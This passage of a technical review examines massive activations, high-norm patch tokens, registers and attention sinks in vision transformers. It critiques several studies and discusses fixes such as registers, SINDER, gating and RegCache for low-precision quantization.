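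The researchers take instability as a sign that a feature describes the whole image. This doesn't follow directly, because a feature that only detected the massive activation would also jump whenever the high norm moved. But detecting a constant should take only a few features, and 4,881 of the 32,768 are unstable, so these tokens probably contain more than a constant.

Subtracting the unstable features from the output tokens raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 80.8 to 81.3 percent, so a classifier evidently doesn't need them. But this subtraction happened after the network had finished, so it can't show whether the network used them earlier.

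### The "texture sink"

Varma, Rufail and colleagues reach a different conclusion about high-norm patches in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (October 2026). They argue that these patches hold texture and background structure, while registers hold higher-level concepts. They examined layer 8 of two DINOv2 Small models, one with registers and one without, and trained separate sparse autoencoders on the registers and on the 2.37 percent of patches with the largest norms. They then used a vision-language model to caption the image patches that most strongly activated each autoencoder feature.

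The researchers measured importance by removing the five most active features from each kind of token and comparing the resulting patch representations with the originals. Cosine similarity fell by 48.17 percent for registers and by 0.31 percent for the patches. They call the high-norm patches a "texture sink", where the model stores structural information so that it doesn't interfere with the rest.

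The main problem is the choice of model. The figure of 2.37 percent comes from DINOv2 ViT-g. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm group in the output of the Small model, which also has no massive activations at any layer, so its top 2.37 percent of patches by norm are the upper end of an ordinary distribution. The Small model's largest-norm patches also resemble their neighbours less than other patches do, at least at the output, which could explain captions about texture. Removing features from about six ordinary patches out of 256 should have little effect, so the drop of 0.31 percent is unsurprising.

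The captions are hard to interpret too. They describe the pixels at a token's position, but a true high-norm token has lost much of its information about those pixels. Registers don't correspond to any pixels, so the captions for their features must describe something else, and the two sets of captions aren't directly comparable.

The large drop for registers probably doesn't measure the importance of their concepts either. Removing the five least active features instead of the five most active reduced similarity by 47.05 percent, almost as much. Each token has only six active features in these autoencoders. If the five least active came from those six, both edits left a single feature. If they came from the inactive ones, removing them changed nothing, and the drop came from replacing the register with an imperfect reconstruction. Complete reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only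 about 0.63 with the original tokens. The experiment needs a control that inserts the full reconstruction without removing any features.

Varma and colleagues recognise that it doesn't matter which features are removed, and they offer another explanation. When they replaced one register with its mean, similarity fell by about 0.01, but when they replaced a second, it dropped abruptly to about 0.50. They infer that the model can do without one register but not two.

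This conflicts with *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, which used the same published model. In that paper, similarity was about 0.96 when all four registers were replaced by their means and about 0.61 when all four were set to zero. Replacing two registers with realistic averages shouldn't do more damage than erasing four. One possible explanation is that the averages were unrealistic, for instance because they combined different registers or kept the rescaling used for the autoencoder. Running both procedures on the same images would resolve the conflict.

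The study still supports the narrower conclusion that the later layers of DINOv2 Small are very sensitive to unusual register values. It tells us little about massive activations, and the researchers limit their claims to one layer of the Small models. They have already trained autoencoders for the Base and Large models, so they could repeat the analysis where high-norm patches exist.

### What remains of the storage account

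There is strong evidence that ordinary vision transformers with true high-norm patches store information about the whole image in them. In four such models, one of these tokens predicts the image's class better than an ordinary patch does, and registers inherit this property. The evidence that the models retrieve this information is much weaker. Lappe and Giese show that retrieval could happen in the last layer of very large models, but the tests so far can't distinguish it from [CLS] changing how much of each of several constants it takes in.

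A token can also store information about the image while acting as a constant bias, because the two functions can use different channels. The massive activation can keep the token's key and most of its value constant, while smaller activations in other channels hold a summary of the image.

Swapping only the smaller entries of high-norm patches between images would directly test whether later layers use the information stored there. In DINOv2 ViT-g without registers, one could keep a dog image's massive activations and replace the other channels of its high-norm patches with those from a single ship image, after every block from the one where the massive activations first appear. If [CLS] then moved towards "ship", later layers must be using the stored content. If nothing changed, the content would be either a by-product or a copy that the model doesn't need. Repeating the swap with [CLS]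 held at its average for several middle layers would help distinguish these two cases, because the high-norm patches would then hold one of the few remaining summaries of the image.

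## Two uses of an attention sink: no update and a shared update

In both the constant-bias and storage accounts, a sink adds something to the tokens that attend to it. In an older account, many sinks add nothing, and attending to them switches a head off. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds of sink in the same vision transformers. The two kinds look alike in an attention map and differ only in their values.

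### When a head has nothing to add

Because softmax weights must sum to one, a head that responds to wheels still has to output a weighted average of the values when the image shows a cat. It can keep this output small by putting nearly all the weight on one token whose value is close to zero. If that token's value has length 0.1 and gets 99 percent of the attention, and the other values have length 10, the output has length at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2. The head could also spread its attention so that the values cancel, but that fails if they share a common component.

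*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists this among the main explanations for sinks. Its definition of a sink also requires low information content, which would exclude a token that distributes useful content, so it is safer to define a sink by attention alone.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention can't solve some tasks without a sink. The proof covers one-way attention, as in language models. In the task it uses, each sequence begins with a marker and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. The model can't do this by shrinking every value to zero, because the average at the trigger depends on those same values. A single-layer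 softmax model with almost no error must therefore put nearly all its attention on the marker at every position except the trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the task with no attention on the marker.

The theorem concerns attention weights and puts no requirement on the size of any activation. Linking sinks to massive activations takes a further argument.

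### From doing nothing to extreme activations

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, supplied that argument in four steps:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts most of its attention on a few uninformative tokens with small values.
2. The scores of those tokens must exceed all the others by a wide margin. With 197 tokens, one token needs a lead of 9.9 to take 99 percent of the attention and 12.2 to take 99.9 percent. No finite lead gives 100 percent.
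3. LayerNorm shrinks large values before the attention layer receives them, so the MLP in the previous block has to write a very large one to produce the margin.
4. Because the softmax never reaches exact zeros, training keeps pushing for a wider margin, and the large values keep growing.

LayerNorm weakens the last two steps of the argument. Once an entry dominates its token, LayerNorm holds its normalized value near a ceiling (19.6 in the 384-channel ViT-S studied), so making the entry larger barely changes the score. The model could widen the margin further only by increasing its learned weights. The argument therefore does more to explain why a large activation would appear than why it would keep growing.

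The first evidence came from BERT, a text model. More than 97 percent of its outliers, defined as activations more than six standard deviations from the mean, fell on separators, full stops and commas. One head gave these tokens nearly all its attention, and their value vectors were small. In ViT-S/16, the outliers fell mainly on background patches, often near the edge of the image, and more than 99 percent were in ten channels. A head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches. Their value vectors were smaller than those of other patches, but not as close to zero as in BERT.

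To test the argument, Bondarenko's group gave attention heads other ways to make no update. Clipped softmax sets attention weights below a cutoff to exactly zero, and gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. In ViT-S/16, the largest value in the attention layers' output averaged 358.5 with ordinary attention, 69 to 75 with clipped softmax, and 86 to 118 with gated attention.

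These reductions support the account, but in the same experiments, adding one LayerNorm right after the patch embedding cut the largest value to 81.1 without changing the softmax. The group added it after noticing that outliers already existed there, before any attention layer. Heads still needed a sink to make no update, yet the model worked with much smaller activations.

Another set of runs is hard to reconcile with the account. A clipping cutoff of about 0.3 percent of a head's attention reduced the largest value from 426 to 99, but a cutoff of about 1 percent left it at 391. An even share among 197 tokens is 0.5 percent, so with the higher cutoff a head could output exactly zero just by attending evenly. The model still produced large values despite having this easier way to make no update, possibly because clipped weights pass back no training signal, which could have made the option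 hard to learn.

### Two hypotheses and their signatures

Fesser and colleagues describe two possible uses of an attention sink. A no-update sink, which they call adaptive NOP after the computer instruction that performs no operation, has a value vector close to zero, so the head barely changes the tokens that attend to the sink. The same head can still do useful work for other tokens. A shared-update sink, which they call broadcast, has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds multiples of that vector to many tokens.

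For a no-update sink, they derived a limit on the length of the value. Suppose every token in some group gives the sink $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output at each of them has length at most $\delta$. If $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value, then

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The other tokens together contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, so they can cancel only that much of the sink's contribution. The rest remains in the output, which can't exceed $\delta$.

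Suppose the longest value vector has length 10 and the output has length at most 0.5. If the sink receives 95 percent of the attention, its value vector can be no longer than (0.5 + 0.5)/0.95, or about 1.05. If it receives only 50 percent, the limit is (0.5 + 5)/0.5 = 11, which rules out nothing because no value vector is longer than 10. The bound therefore shows that the sink's value is small only when the sink is strong, so for weaker sinks the value has to be measured.

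The choice of threshold also affects how many sinks a study finds. Fesser's group counted 0.25 no-update sinks per image in a ViT-L they trained when they required 90 percent of tokens to give the sink at least half their attention. The count fell to 0.02 when they required this of every token.

A shared update has a different signature. If one sink dominates a head, the outputs at all tokens, stacked as the rows of a matrix, are approximately

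$$O\approx a_s v_s^{\top}$$

where $a_s$ lists the weight that each token gives the sink. Every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has a rank of about one. The group measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Singular values of 10, 2 and 1, for example, give (100 + 4 + 1)/100 = 1.05.

Adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged, so a stable rank near one doesn't mean that the tokens are becoming alike.

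### Two toy tasks

Fesser's group built a small task for each hypothesis, so that they knew in advance what the sink had to do.

In the no-update task, a model with one attention head received sequences of 32 tokens, all random except for a fixed first token. The model had to output some of the random tokens unchanged, which required attention to add nothing, and output the others as zero, which required attention to cancel them. The fixed token received 99.29 percent of the attention from tokens that needed no update and 1.22 percent from the others. After the output matrix, the fixed token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

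The group then changed either the fixed token's value or the attention to it:

| Change | Task error | Change in output, tokens needing no update | Change in output, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink's value set to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Sink's value replaced by an ordinary token's | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Attention to the sink removed | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

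Setting the sink's value to zero hardly mattered because it was almost zero already. Replacing it with an ordinary value did great damage, mostly to the tokens that relied on the sink, so the attention could have carried a large update if the value had not been so small. Swapping in the sink's value from another sequence changed nothing, which was inevitable in a one-layer model because the fixed token has the same value in every sequence.

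Sinks also formed in a version of the task where the model only had to reduce an update rather than remove it. They formed fastest when about half the tokens needed no update.

In the shared-update task, a two-layer model had to find the source token, whose vector pointed furthest along a fixed direction, rotate that vector, and add the result to every token. The source token's position and content varied between sequences. In both layers, more than 90 percent of attention went to the source token.

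To find out which layer carried the content, the group replaced the source token's value with one from a second sequence, the donor. If that value carried the content, the output should move towards the answer required by the donor's source token.

| Source token's value | Layer 1: error on original answer | Layer 1: error on donor's answer | Layer 2: error on original answer | Layer 2: error on donor's answer |
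|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.048 | 1.914 | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Set to zero | 4.365 | 6.885 | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| Taken from the donor's source token | 0.102 | 1.868 | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| Taken from another donor token | 0.255 | 1.888 | 2.013 | 2.123 |

The change in output after the swap had a cosine similarity of 0.944 to the predicted change in layer 2, but only 0.162 in layer 1. Yet setting the value to zero did more damage in layer 1 than in layer 2. As with registers, zeroing a value shows that later layers depend on it but doesn't show what it carries.

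### What DINOv2 and OpenCLIP do

Fesser and colleagues then examined DINOv2 ViT-L, DINOv2 ViT-g and OpenCLIP ViT-L/16. In all three, [CLS] is the main sink in the early layers, and patches are the main sinks in deeper ones. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L and the giant version of the image encoder EVA show the same shift, which is more pronounced in EVA.

Only some heads have sinks. In DINOv2 ViT-L, certain heads have one for nearly 80 percent of images, while neighbouring heads never do.

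In DINOv2 ViT-g, the sinks fall into two groups. Most sinks in the early-to-middle layers have value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, as expected for no-update sinks. Sinks in deeper layers have value vectors of ordinary length, and their heads produce updates with a stable rank close to one, as expected for shared-update sinks. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L also has both groups.

In DINOv2 ViT-g with registers, the registers take nearly all the attention that would otherwise go to sinks among the patches and [CLS]. Most of the resulting sinks have small values, while a smaller group has ordinary values and nearly rank-one updates, so both uses persist.

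The group repeated its causal tests in pretrained models, measuring how much each change altered the patch tokens in the final layer:

| Change | No-update sinks | Shared-update sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Sink's value set to zero | little effect | clear effect |
| Replaced by another sink's value | little effect | much less effect than an ordinary value |
| Replaced by an ordinary token's value | disruptive | disruptive |
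| Attention to the sink removed | disruptive | clear effect |

The results for no-update sinks closely match the toy task. They are good evidence that these heads use the sink to avoid changing the patches, because removing the sink's value has little effect but replacing it with an ordinary value causes damage.

Removing attention from a sink is disruptive partly because that attention has to go elsewhere. In these tests, it went to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, so the head began to add ordinary values. The outcome can differ if another suitable sink is available. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied vision-language models, where a language model processes both text and image tokens. When the researchers removed a sink among the image tokens, its attention went to the text sink, and the model's answers barely changed.

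### A constant or a message about the image

A shared update is consistent with either of the main accounts of massive activations. The sink acts as a constant bias if it adds the same vector for every image, and it distributes stored information if the vector depends on the image. Both cases give a stable rank near one within any single image, so that measurement can't distinguish them.

Stacking the updates from several images would help distinguish a vector that is the same for every image from one that changes between images. Suppose a head adds one vector to all the tokens in each of 20 images. The stable rank of the combined matrix stays near one if the vector is always the same, and rises to 20 if the 20 vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another.

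Swapping values between images is a more direct test. In the toy task, where the content matters, inserting the donor's source value in layer 2 changed the output by 1.363, almost as much as inserting an ordinary value (1.386). In the pretrained models, inserting another sink's value had much less effect than inserting an ordinary value, which suggests that the shared update in the tested heads varies little from image to image.

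That would favour the constant-bias account, and it agrees with the experiments that replaced registers with their averages. It would also make "broadcast" a slightly misleading name for what these heads do, since a message that barely changes gives the other tokens little information about the image.

But the swap doesn't rule out the storage account. It covered only selected heads, and information about the image could reach the patches through others. It also measured the effect on patch tokens, whereas the best evidence for retrieval, from Lappe and Giese, concerns what [CLS] collects in the last layer. A sink could add nearly the same vector to every patch and still give [CLS] image-specific information through a different head. Repeating the swap in every head at once, using the same donor image for all of them, and measuring [CLS] as well as the patches would test both possibilities.

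### Where massive activations come in

Fesser and colleagues classify sinks by their values and the updates they produce, not by the size of the activations in the residual stream. Their study therefore doesn't show which kind of sink carries massive activations. It does offer a way that massive activations could help. In a simplified head, they write the sink's score as

$$\text{score}=\frac{\lambda\,\sigma\,\gamma}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

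Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the attending token has the feature that triggers the sink, $\sigma$ is the strength of the head's query and key weights in that direction, and $\gamma$ is the length of the sink token. A model can raise the score by increasing $\sigma$, which the researchers observed in the toy no-update task, or by increasing $\gamma$ with a massive activation. They caution that neither increase proves that a head is doing nothing.

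The formula leaves out LayerNorm, which removes differences in length between token vectors before attention. In a pre-norm vision transformer, a massive activation can therefore raise the score only by changing the token vector's direction so that its key has a larger dot product with the queries.

Because of LayerNorm, one massive activation could also serve both uses, making the same patch a different kind of sink in different heads. In the 1,024-channel token with an entry of 300, LayerNorm shrinks the other entries to about a tenth of their usual size. If a head's value matrix gives the large channel no weight, the token's value will be roughly a tenth of the ordinary length, and the token becomes a no-update sink. If the matrix gives that channel an average weight, the value will have an ordinary length and be nearly the same in every image, so the token becomes a shared-update sink.

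This token would be a no-update sink by the 0.2 standard only in a head whose value weights for the large channel are less than about 17 percent of the average length. In the language models in *Which the Eye Fears*, the value matrices as a whole don't fall that low, and are typically at more than half the average. Individual heads could still fall below 17 percent.

In DINOv2 ViT-g, high-norm patches separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40, while [CLS] is the main sink in the early layers. Some of the no-update sinks in the early-to-middle layers may therefore have no massive activations, and the shared-update sinks in deeper layers are more likely to be high-norm patches. If so, massive activations in this model mainly help to add a constant. The GPT-2 experiments described earlier also suggest this, because massive activations still formed when an extra key and value fixed at zero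 gave heads an easy way to make no update.

Neither use strictly requires a massive activation. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues found that they could suppress either massive activations or sinks in language models without making text prediction worse. They suggest that sinks also make some heads in these models rely more on nearby words.

Whether massive activations accompany sinks that make no update or sinks that make a shared one has not been measured in vision transformers, but the measurement would be simple. For every sink in DINOv2 ViT-g, one could record the largest entry of its token in the stream entering that block, the length of its value vector, and the stable rank of the update. The version with registers would be even easier to check because only one of its four registers carries massive activations. If that register has value vectors of ordinary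 length in most heads while the other three have short ones, massive activations mainly accompany shared updates. The opposite pattern would support Bondarenko's account.

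## What happens when they are moved or prevented

To keep massive activations out of patch tokens, researchers have added registers to hold them instead, fine-tuned models to weaken the weights that produce them, and added components to the attention layer that serve the same function as the activations. The benefit is small for image classification, large for one object-finding algorithm, and largest for models that run in low-precision arithmetic.

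### Moving them into registers

A model trained with registers still develops massive activations. In DINOv2 ViT-g with four registers, they all sit in one register. Registers remove the high-norm patches but leave the ordinary patches much as they were. In tests by Darcet and colleagues, a linear probe identified the position of ordinary patches 66.3 percent of the time in a model without registers. In a model with four registers, it identified the position of all patches 65.8 percent of the time, and the error in reconstructing pixels was also about the same (16.0 against 15.9).

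The registers' norms cluster at a few distinct levels, unlike those of the high-norm patches they replace. Darcet's group left this unexplained, but it would make sense if each register held nearly the same large values in every image. Four registers add less than 2 percent to the model's computation. The main drawback is having to retrain the model from scratch.

Test-time registers require no retraining. Jiang and colleagues add a blank token to a finished model and make the register neurons fire only there. The weights stay the same, so any difference in results comes from the edit. Measuring the effect of trained registers requires comparing two separately trained models, which can differ by chance. Jiang and colleagues give this as a possible reason why the released DINOv2 ViT-L is 0.4 points more accurate on ImageNet with registers than without.

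### Fine-tuning the weights

Wang and colleagues repaired DINOv2 ViT-g with a method they call SINDER. It uses their finding that the weights alone predict the direction $\nu_i$ of high-norm tokens after block $i$. Each patch token $x_t$ gets the score

$$l_t=\left|\frac{x_t}{\lVert x_t\rVert}\cdot\nu_i\right|$$

which is 1 for a token along that direction and 0 for a token at right angles to it. A patch counts as defective if its score is more than four standard deviations from the image's average. Fine-tuning then repeats four steps:

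1. Take an image and find the first layer with at least three defective patches.
2. For each defective patch, compute a target from the surrounding 3 × 3 patches, giving less weight to those that also point along $\nu_i$.
3. Adjust the ten layers leading up to that point so that the defective patches move closer to their targets.
4. Stop when more than 75 percent of the last 500 images have no layer with three or more defective patches.

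Only the singular values of the weight matrices change, so each matrix keeps its directions but stretches them by different amounts. Most of the leading singular values became smaller, especially in layers 5 to 25. The repair used 30,000 ImageNet images and took about six hours on one GPU. Tight limits on what could change were essential. Training the singular values and biases of all linear layers reduced accuracy in a nearest-neighbour test to 6.6 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for the original model.

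SINDER lowered DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is surprising because silencing the register neurons in OpenCLIP lowered that model's accuracy by 15.7. Perhaps the two defective patches that SINDER's stopping rule allows in every layer are enough to serve as attention sinks, or perhaps the new weights supply the missing constant in some other way. Measuring the largest entries and the [CLS] attention in the repaired model would help distinguish these explanations.

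### Giving attention another route

Fesser and colleagues gave the attention layer a separate component for each of the two uses of a sink. For heads that should make no update, they added a gate that multiplies each entry of the head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. The head's output can then be close to zero regardless of where it attends.

For shared updates, they added a global pathway that runs alongside attention. In each block, it combines all the normalised tokens $\tilde x_j$ into one vector and adds a multiple of that vector to every token:

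$$g=\sum_j \pi_j W_V\tilde x_j,\qquad x_i'=x_i+o_i+\gamma_i W_O\,g$$

The weights $\pi_j$ sum to one, $o_i$ is the usual attention update, and $\gamma_i$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each receiving token. The vector $g$ doesn't belong to any token, so no patch has to attract attention in order to distribute it.

With the pathway alone, the strongest sink in the second layer still drew 91 percent of the attention in the toy task, where a model must copy one token's content to all the others. The group therefore added a training penalty on the part of the attention update that all tokens share. If two tokens receive updates of (3, 1) and (1, −1), the shared part is (2, 0), with a squared length of 4. The updates have an average squared length of 6, so the penalty is 4/6, or about 0.67. With the penalty, the sink's share of attention fell to 6 percent and the task error stayed about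 the same.

The group then trained ViT-L models with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to give similar vectors to different views of an image. Gating removed the few no-update sinks (0.25 per image), but shared-update sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, or from 0.02 to 1.56 under a stricter counting rule. Adding the pathway and the penalty to the gated model reduced shared-update sinks from 3.80 to 0.53.

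Gating may encourage shared-update sinks because a gated head can always attend to one token and use the gate to control which tokens receive the update. Gating also reduced high token norms in these experiments. If the gated model with 3.80 sinks per image also had lower norms, shared updates can become more common without massive activations. That would weaken the link between shared updates and massive activations suggested by the deeper layers of DINOv2 ViT-g.

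### Results on standard tasks

The table shows each score before and after the change. Classification is accuracy on ImageNet, and segmentation is the overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20k. Both are percentages and come from linear classifiers on frozen features. Depth is the error on NYUd, where lower is better. Discovery is the percentage of objects that the LOST algorithm located correctly in VOC 2007.

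| Change | Model | Study | Classification | Segmentation | Depth | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained registers | DINOv2 ViT-L, ImageNet-22k | Darcet and colleagues | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| Trained registers | DeiT-III ViT-B | Darcet and colleagues | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| Trained registers | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, own data | Darcet and colleagues | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
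| Trained registers | DINOv2 ViT-L, released | Jiang and colleagues | 86.3 → 86.7 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 0.387 → 0.382 | 32.2 → 56.2 |
| Test-time register | DINOv2 ViT-L, released | Jiang and colleagues | 86.3 → 86.3 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 0.387 → 0.378 | 32.2 → 53.8 |
| Test-time register | OpenCLIP, released | Jiang and colleagues | 77.4 → 77.5 | 40.2 → 40.3 | 0.603 → 0.595 | 30.8 → 30.9 |
| Trained registers | DINOv2 ViT-g, released | Wang and colleagues | 86.5 → 87.1 | 48.8 → 49.0 | 0.370 → 0.367 | – |
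| SINDER | DINOv2 ViT-g, released | Wang and colleagues | 86.5 → 86.3 | 48.8 → 51.1 | 0.370 → 0.337 | – |
| Gating | LeJEPA ViT-L | Fesser and colleagues | 60.2 → 61.0 | 21.2 → 21.6 | – | – |
| Global pathway and penalty | LeJEPA ViT-L | Fesser and colleagues | 60.2 → 54.9 | 21.2 → 18.1 | – | – |
| Gating, pathway and penalty | LeJEPA ViT-L | Fesser and colleagues | 60.2 → 60.6 | 21.2 → 21.7 | – | – |

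The studies used different checkpoints, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Darcet's group trained its own models, Jiang's and Wang's groups used released models of different sizes, and Fesser's group trained for only 50 epochs.

#### Why object discovery gains most

LOST connects every pair of patches whose features are positively correlated, starts from the patch with the fewest connections, and expands to patches that resemble it. This works if the object takes up less of the image than the background. LOST can start in the wrong place if a high-norm patch in an empty sky has the fewest connections.

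The two tasks also use features from different places in the network. In the released DINOv2 ViT-L, the last block removes the large values, so the linear classifiers for segmentation receive output tokens without them. For object discovery, Jiang's group ran LOST on keys, queries and values from the last four layers, which the network computes while the large values are still present. This could explain why the same edit added 21.6 points to object discovery but only 0.9 to segmentation.

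OpenCLIP gained almost nothing in object discovery with either kind of register, probably because its value features already filter out the high-norm patches. High norms don't fully explain DINOv2's poor results with LOST. Trained registers closed only about three quarters of the gap between Darcet's DINOv2 and the original DINO, which locates 61.9 percent of objects.

#### Other comparisons

SINDER improved segmentation in DINOv2 ViT-g by 2.3 points, while trained registers improved it by 0.2. This may be partly because SINDER trains defective patches to resemble their neighbours, which helps segmentation regardless of its effect on the norms. The difference was larger in segmentation without human labels. Using CAUSE on VOC 2012, the original model scored 55.8, the model repaired with SINDER 62.9, and the model with trained registers 48.9. For depth estimation, SINDER gave the best results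 with a simple linear layer but was slightly worse than the original with a more complex decoder (0.249 against 0.242). Removing the defects may matter less when the decoder can compensate for them.

The results for gating and the global pathway come from a single training run of each model. The two models with the pathway also started with a different scale for their attention and MLP updates, and there was no baseline with that scale. The poor result for the pathway without gating could therefore have more than one cause.

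A separate set of LeJEPA models provides stronger evidence, because the group trained each version three times, for 100 epochs. Segmentation scores averaged 16.6 for the baseline, 18.7 with registers, 18.6 with elementwise gating and 20.0 with both. ImageNet accuracy stayed between 69.3 and 69.5 percent. Using both improved segmentation more than either did alone, but by less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that registers and gates don't do exactly the same thing.

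### Why one large value ruins a low-precision grid

A quantized model rounds the inputs of its matrix multiplications to a small set of levels, 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. The largest value determines the spacing between the levels. Often all the tokens share the same spacing, so a large value in one patch makes the rounding coarser in all the others.

The table shows what happens to three ordinary values, 0.25, 0.90 and 1.30, when the levels are evenly spaced from zero to the layer's largest value.

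| Largest value | Bits | Spacing | 0.25 becomes | 0.90 becomes | 1.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| 150 | 8 | 0.59 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the largest value is 150, quantization preserves only that value exactly. With 8 bits, 0.90 and 1.30 become indistinguishable, and with 4 bits, all three smaller values become zero.

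Kim and colleagues saw the large activations begin in the blocks that are most sensitive to quantization. Those blocks are probably so sensitive because the large neuron values enter the second MLP matrix directly. In later blocks, the massive activation is in the residual stream and reaches the matrices only through LayerNorm, which limits it to about 28 in a 768-channel model with gains of 1.

To confirm that the large values cause the damage, Kim's group gave the tokens containing them their own quantization scale, so that these values no longer affected the other tokens. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of base-size models under this scheme, ordinary 8-bit quantization, and the group's own method, RegCache.

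| Encoder | Full precision | 8 bits | 8 bits, outlier tokens on their own scale | 8 bits with RegCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.3 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 59.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 70.2 | 46.1 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| SigLIP | 76.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| SigLIP2 | 78.5 | 26.0 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| DINOv2 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 76.6 | 22.3 |

### How RegCache works

RegCache supplies a ready-made attention sink just before the point where the model would create its own. It needs no training, and preparing a model takes about an hour on one GPU:

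1. **Find the sensitive layer.** Quantize one layer at a time and choose the one that reduces accuracy most.
2. **Collect outlier tokens.** Run 50,000 images and keep the 100 tokens with the largest activations at that layer. Repeat the search in up to three earlier blocks.
3. **Cache their keys and values.** Run the unquantized model, average the keys and values of the collected tokens in each attention layer, and insert up to 15 copies of the averages into the quantized model. The insertion starts at or shortly before the sensitive block and continues to the last block, except in DINOv2, where inserting at only one layer worked better.
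4. **Delete what remains.** For each new image, remove the few tokens that still have the largest activations at the sensitive layer.

The cached token consists only of keys and values. Other tokens can attend to it, but it never passes through an MLP, so it adds no large neuron values to the quantized inputs. RegCache reduced the largest activation at the sensitive layer from 148 to 15 in SigLIP2 and from 36 to 4 in SigLIP. It increased running time by at most 1.5 percent.

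Accuracy depends on the block where the cached tokens are first inserted. In SigLIP2, it dropped sharply when they first appeared in the block immediately after the sensitive one, because the large values had already caused harm by then.

#### Caching and deletion separately

Caching and deletion contribute differently in the two SigLIP models:

| 8-bit model | SigLIP | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without RegCache | 69.7 | 26.0 |
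| Caching only | 74.4 | 23.8 |
| Deletion only | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.4 |

In SigLIP, caching alone recovered 4.7 of the 6.3 points lost to quantization. This suggests that patches are less likely to develop large activations when a sink is already available. If so, the attention layers help determine whether the MLP neurons fire, which the search for register neurons did not settle. But caching alone didn't help SigLIP2, so the same explanation can't apply to both models. Recording the largest activation with caching alone would test the explanation for SigLIP.

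Deleting the tokens alone lowered SigLIP's score by 27 points, but deleting them did no harm once the cached tokens were in place. This fits the constant-bias account, because an average over other images could replace what the deleted tokens supplied.

In 8-bit CLIP, clipping the large values raised accuracy from 34.0 to 47.3 percent, while RegCache reached 59.7 percent. Clipping reduces the range of the activations but also changes the ones that later layers depend on. A version of Jiang's method that silences the register neurons and supplies a cached register reached 44.3 percent.

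RegCache barely helped DINOv2, even though giving the outlier tokens their own scale raised DINOv2's accuracy from 19.2 to 76.6 percent. Large values evidently cause most of the damage in this model too, but the cached tokens don't prevent it. RegCache treats only one region of the network, and DINOv2 has other sensitive layers.

#### Combining it with other methods

More advanced quantization methods already compensate for large values at 8 bits, so RegCache adds little to them there, but it helps more at fewer bits. Averaged over five such methods, RegCache raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.8 points at 8 bits, 11.2 at 6 bits and 15.7 at 4 bits. The largest gain was with the ERQ method at 4 bits, where accuracy rose from 1.6 to 46.1 percent.

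Deleting patches causes another problem for segmentation, which needs a prediction for every part of the image, so Kim's group filled each gap with the average of the surrounding patches. In 8-bit SigLIP, the segmentation score rose from 30.3 to 32.5, close to the full-precision model's 32.9.

### Vision-language models

Large values in the image encoder can also affect vision-language models. With its encoder quantized to 4 bits, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 32.0 on the question-answering test VQAv2. RegCache raised the score to 42.7, compared with 77.1 for the full-precision model.

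Researchers disagree about whether, at ordinary precision, the language model attends to the encoder's high-norm tokens. Jiang's group studied LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, whose encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14. They averaged the attention from the answer token to the image tokens over all layers and heads of the language model, and found spots of high attention at the high-norm patches. When they moved the high norms into a test-time register and did not pass that register to the language model, the spots disappeared.

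Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found instead that the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B largely ignores the encoder's high-norm tokens. Some other image tokens act as sinks in the language model, and these sinks align with the start-of-text token after the second layer's MLP.

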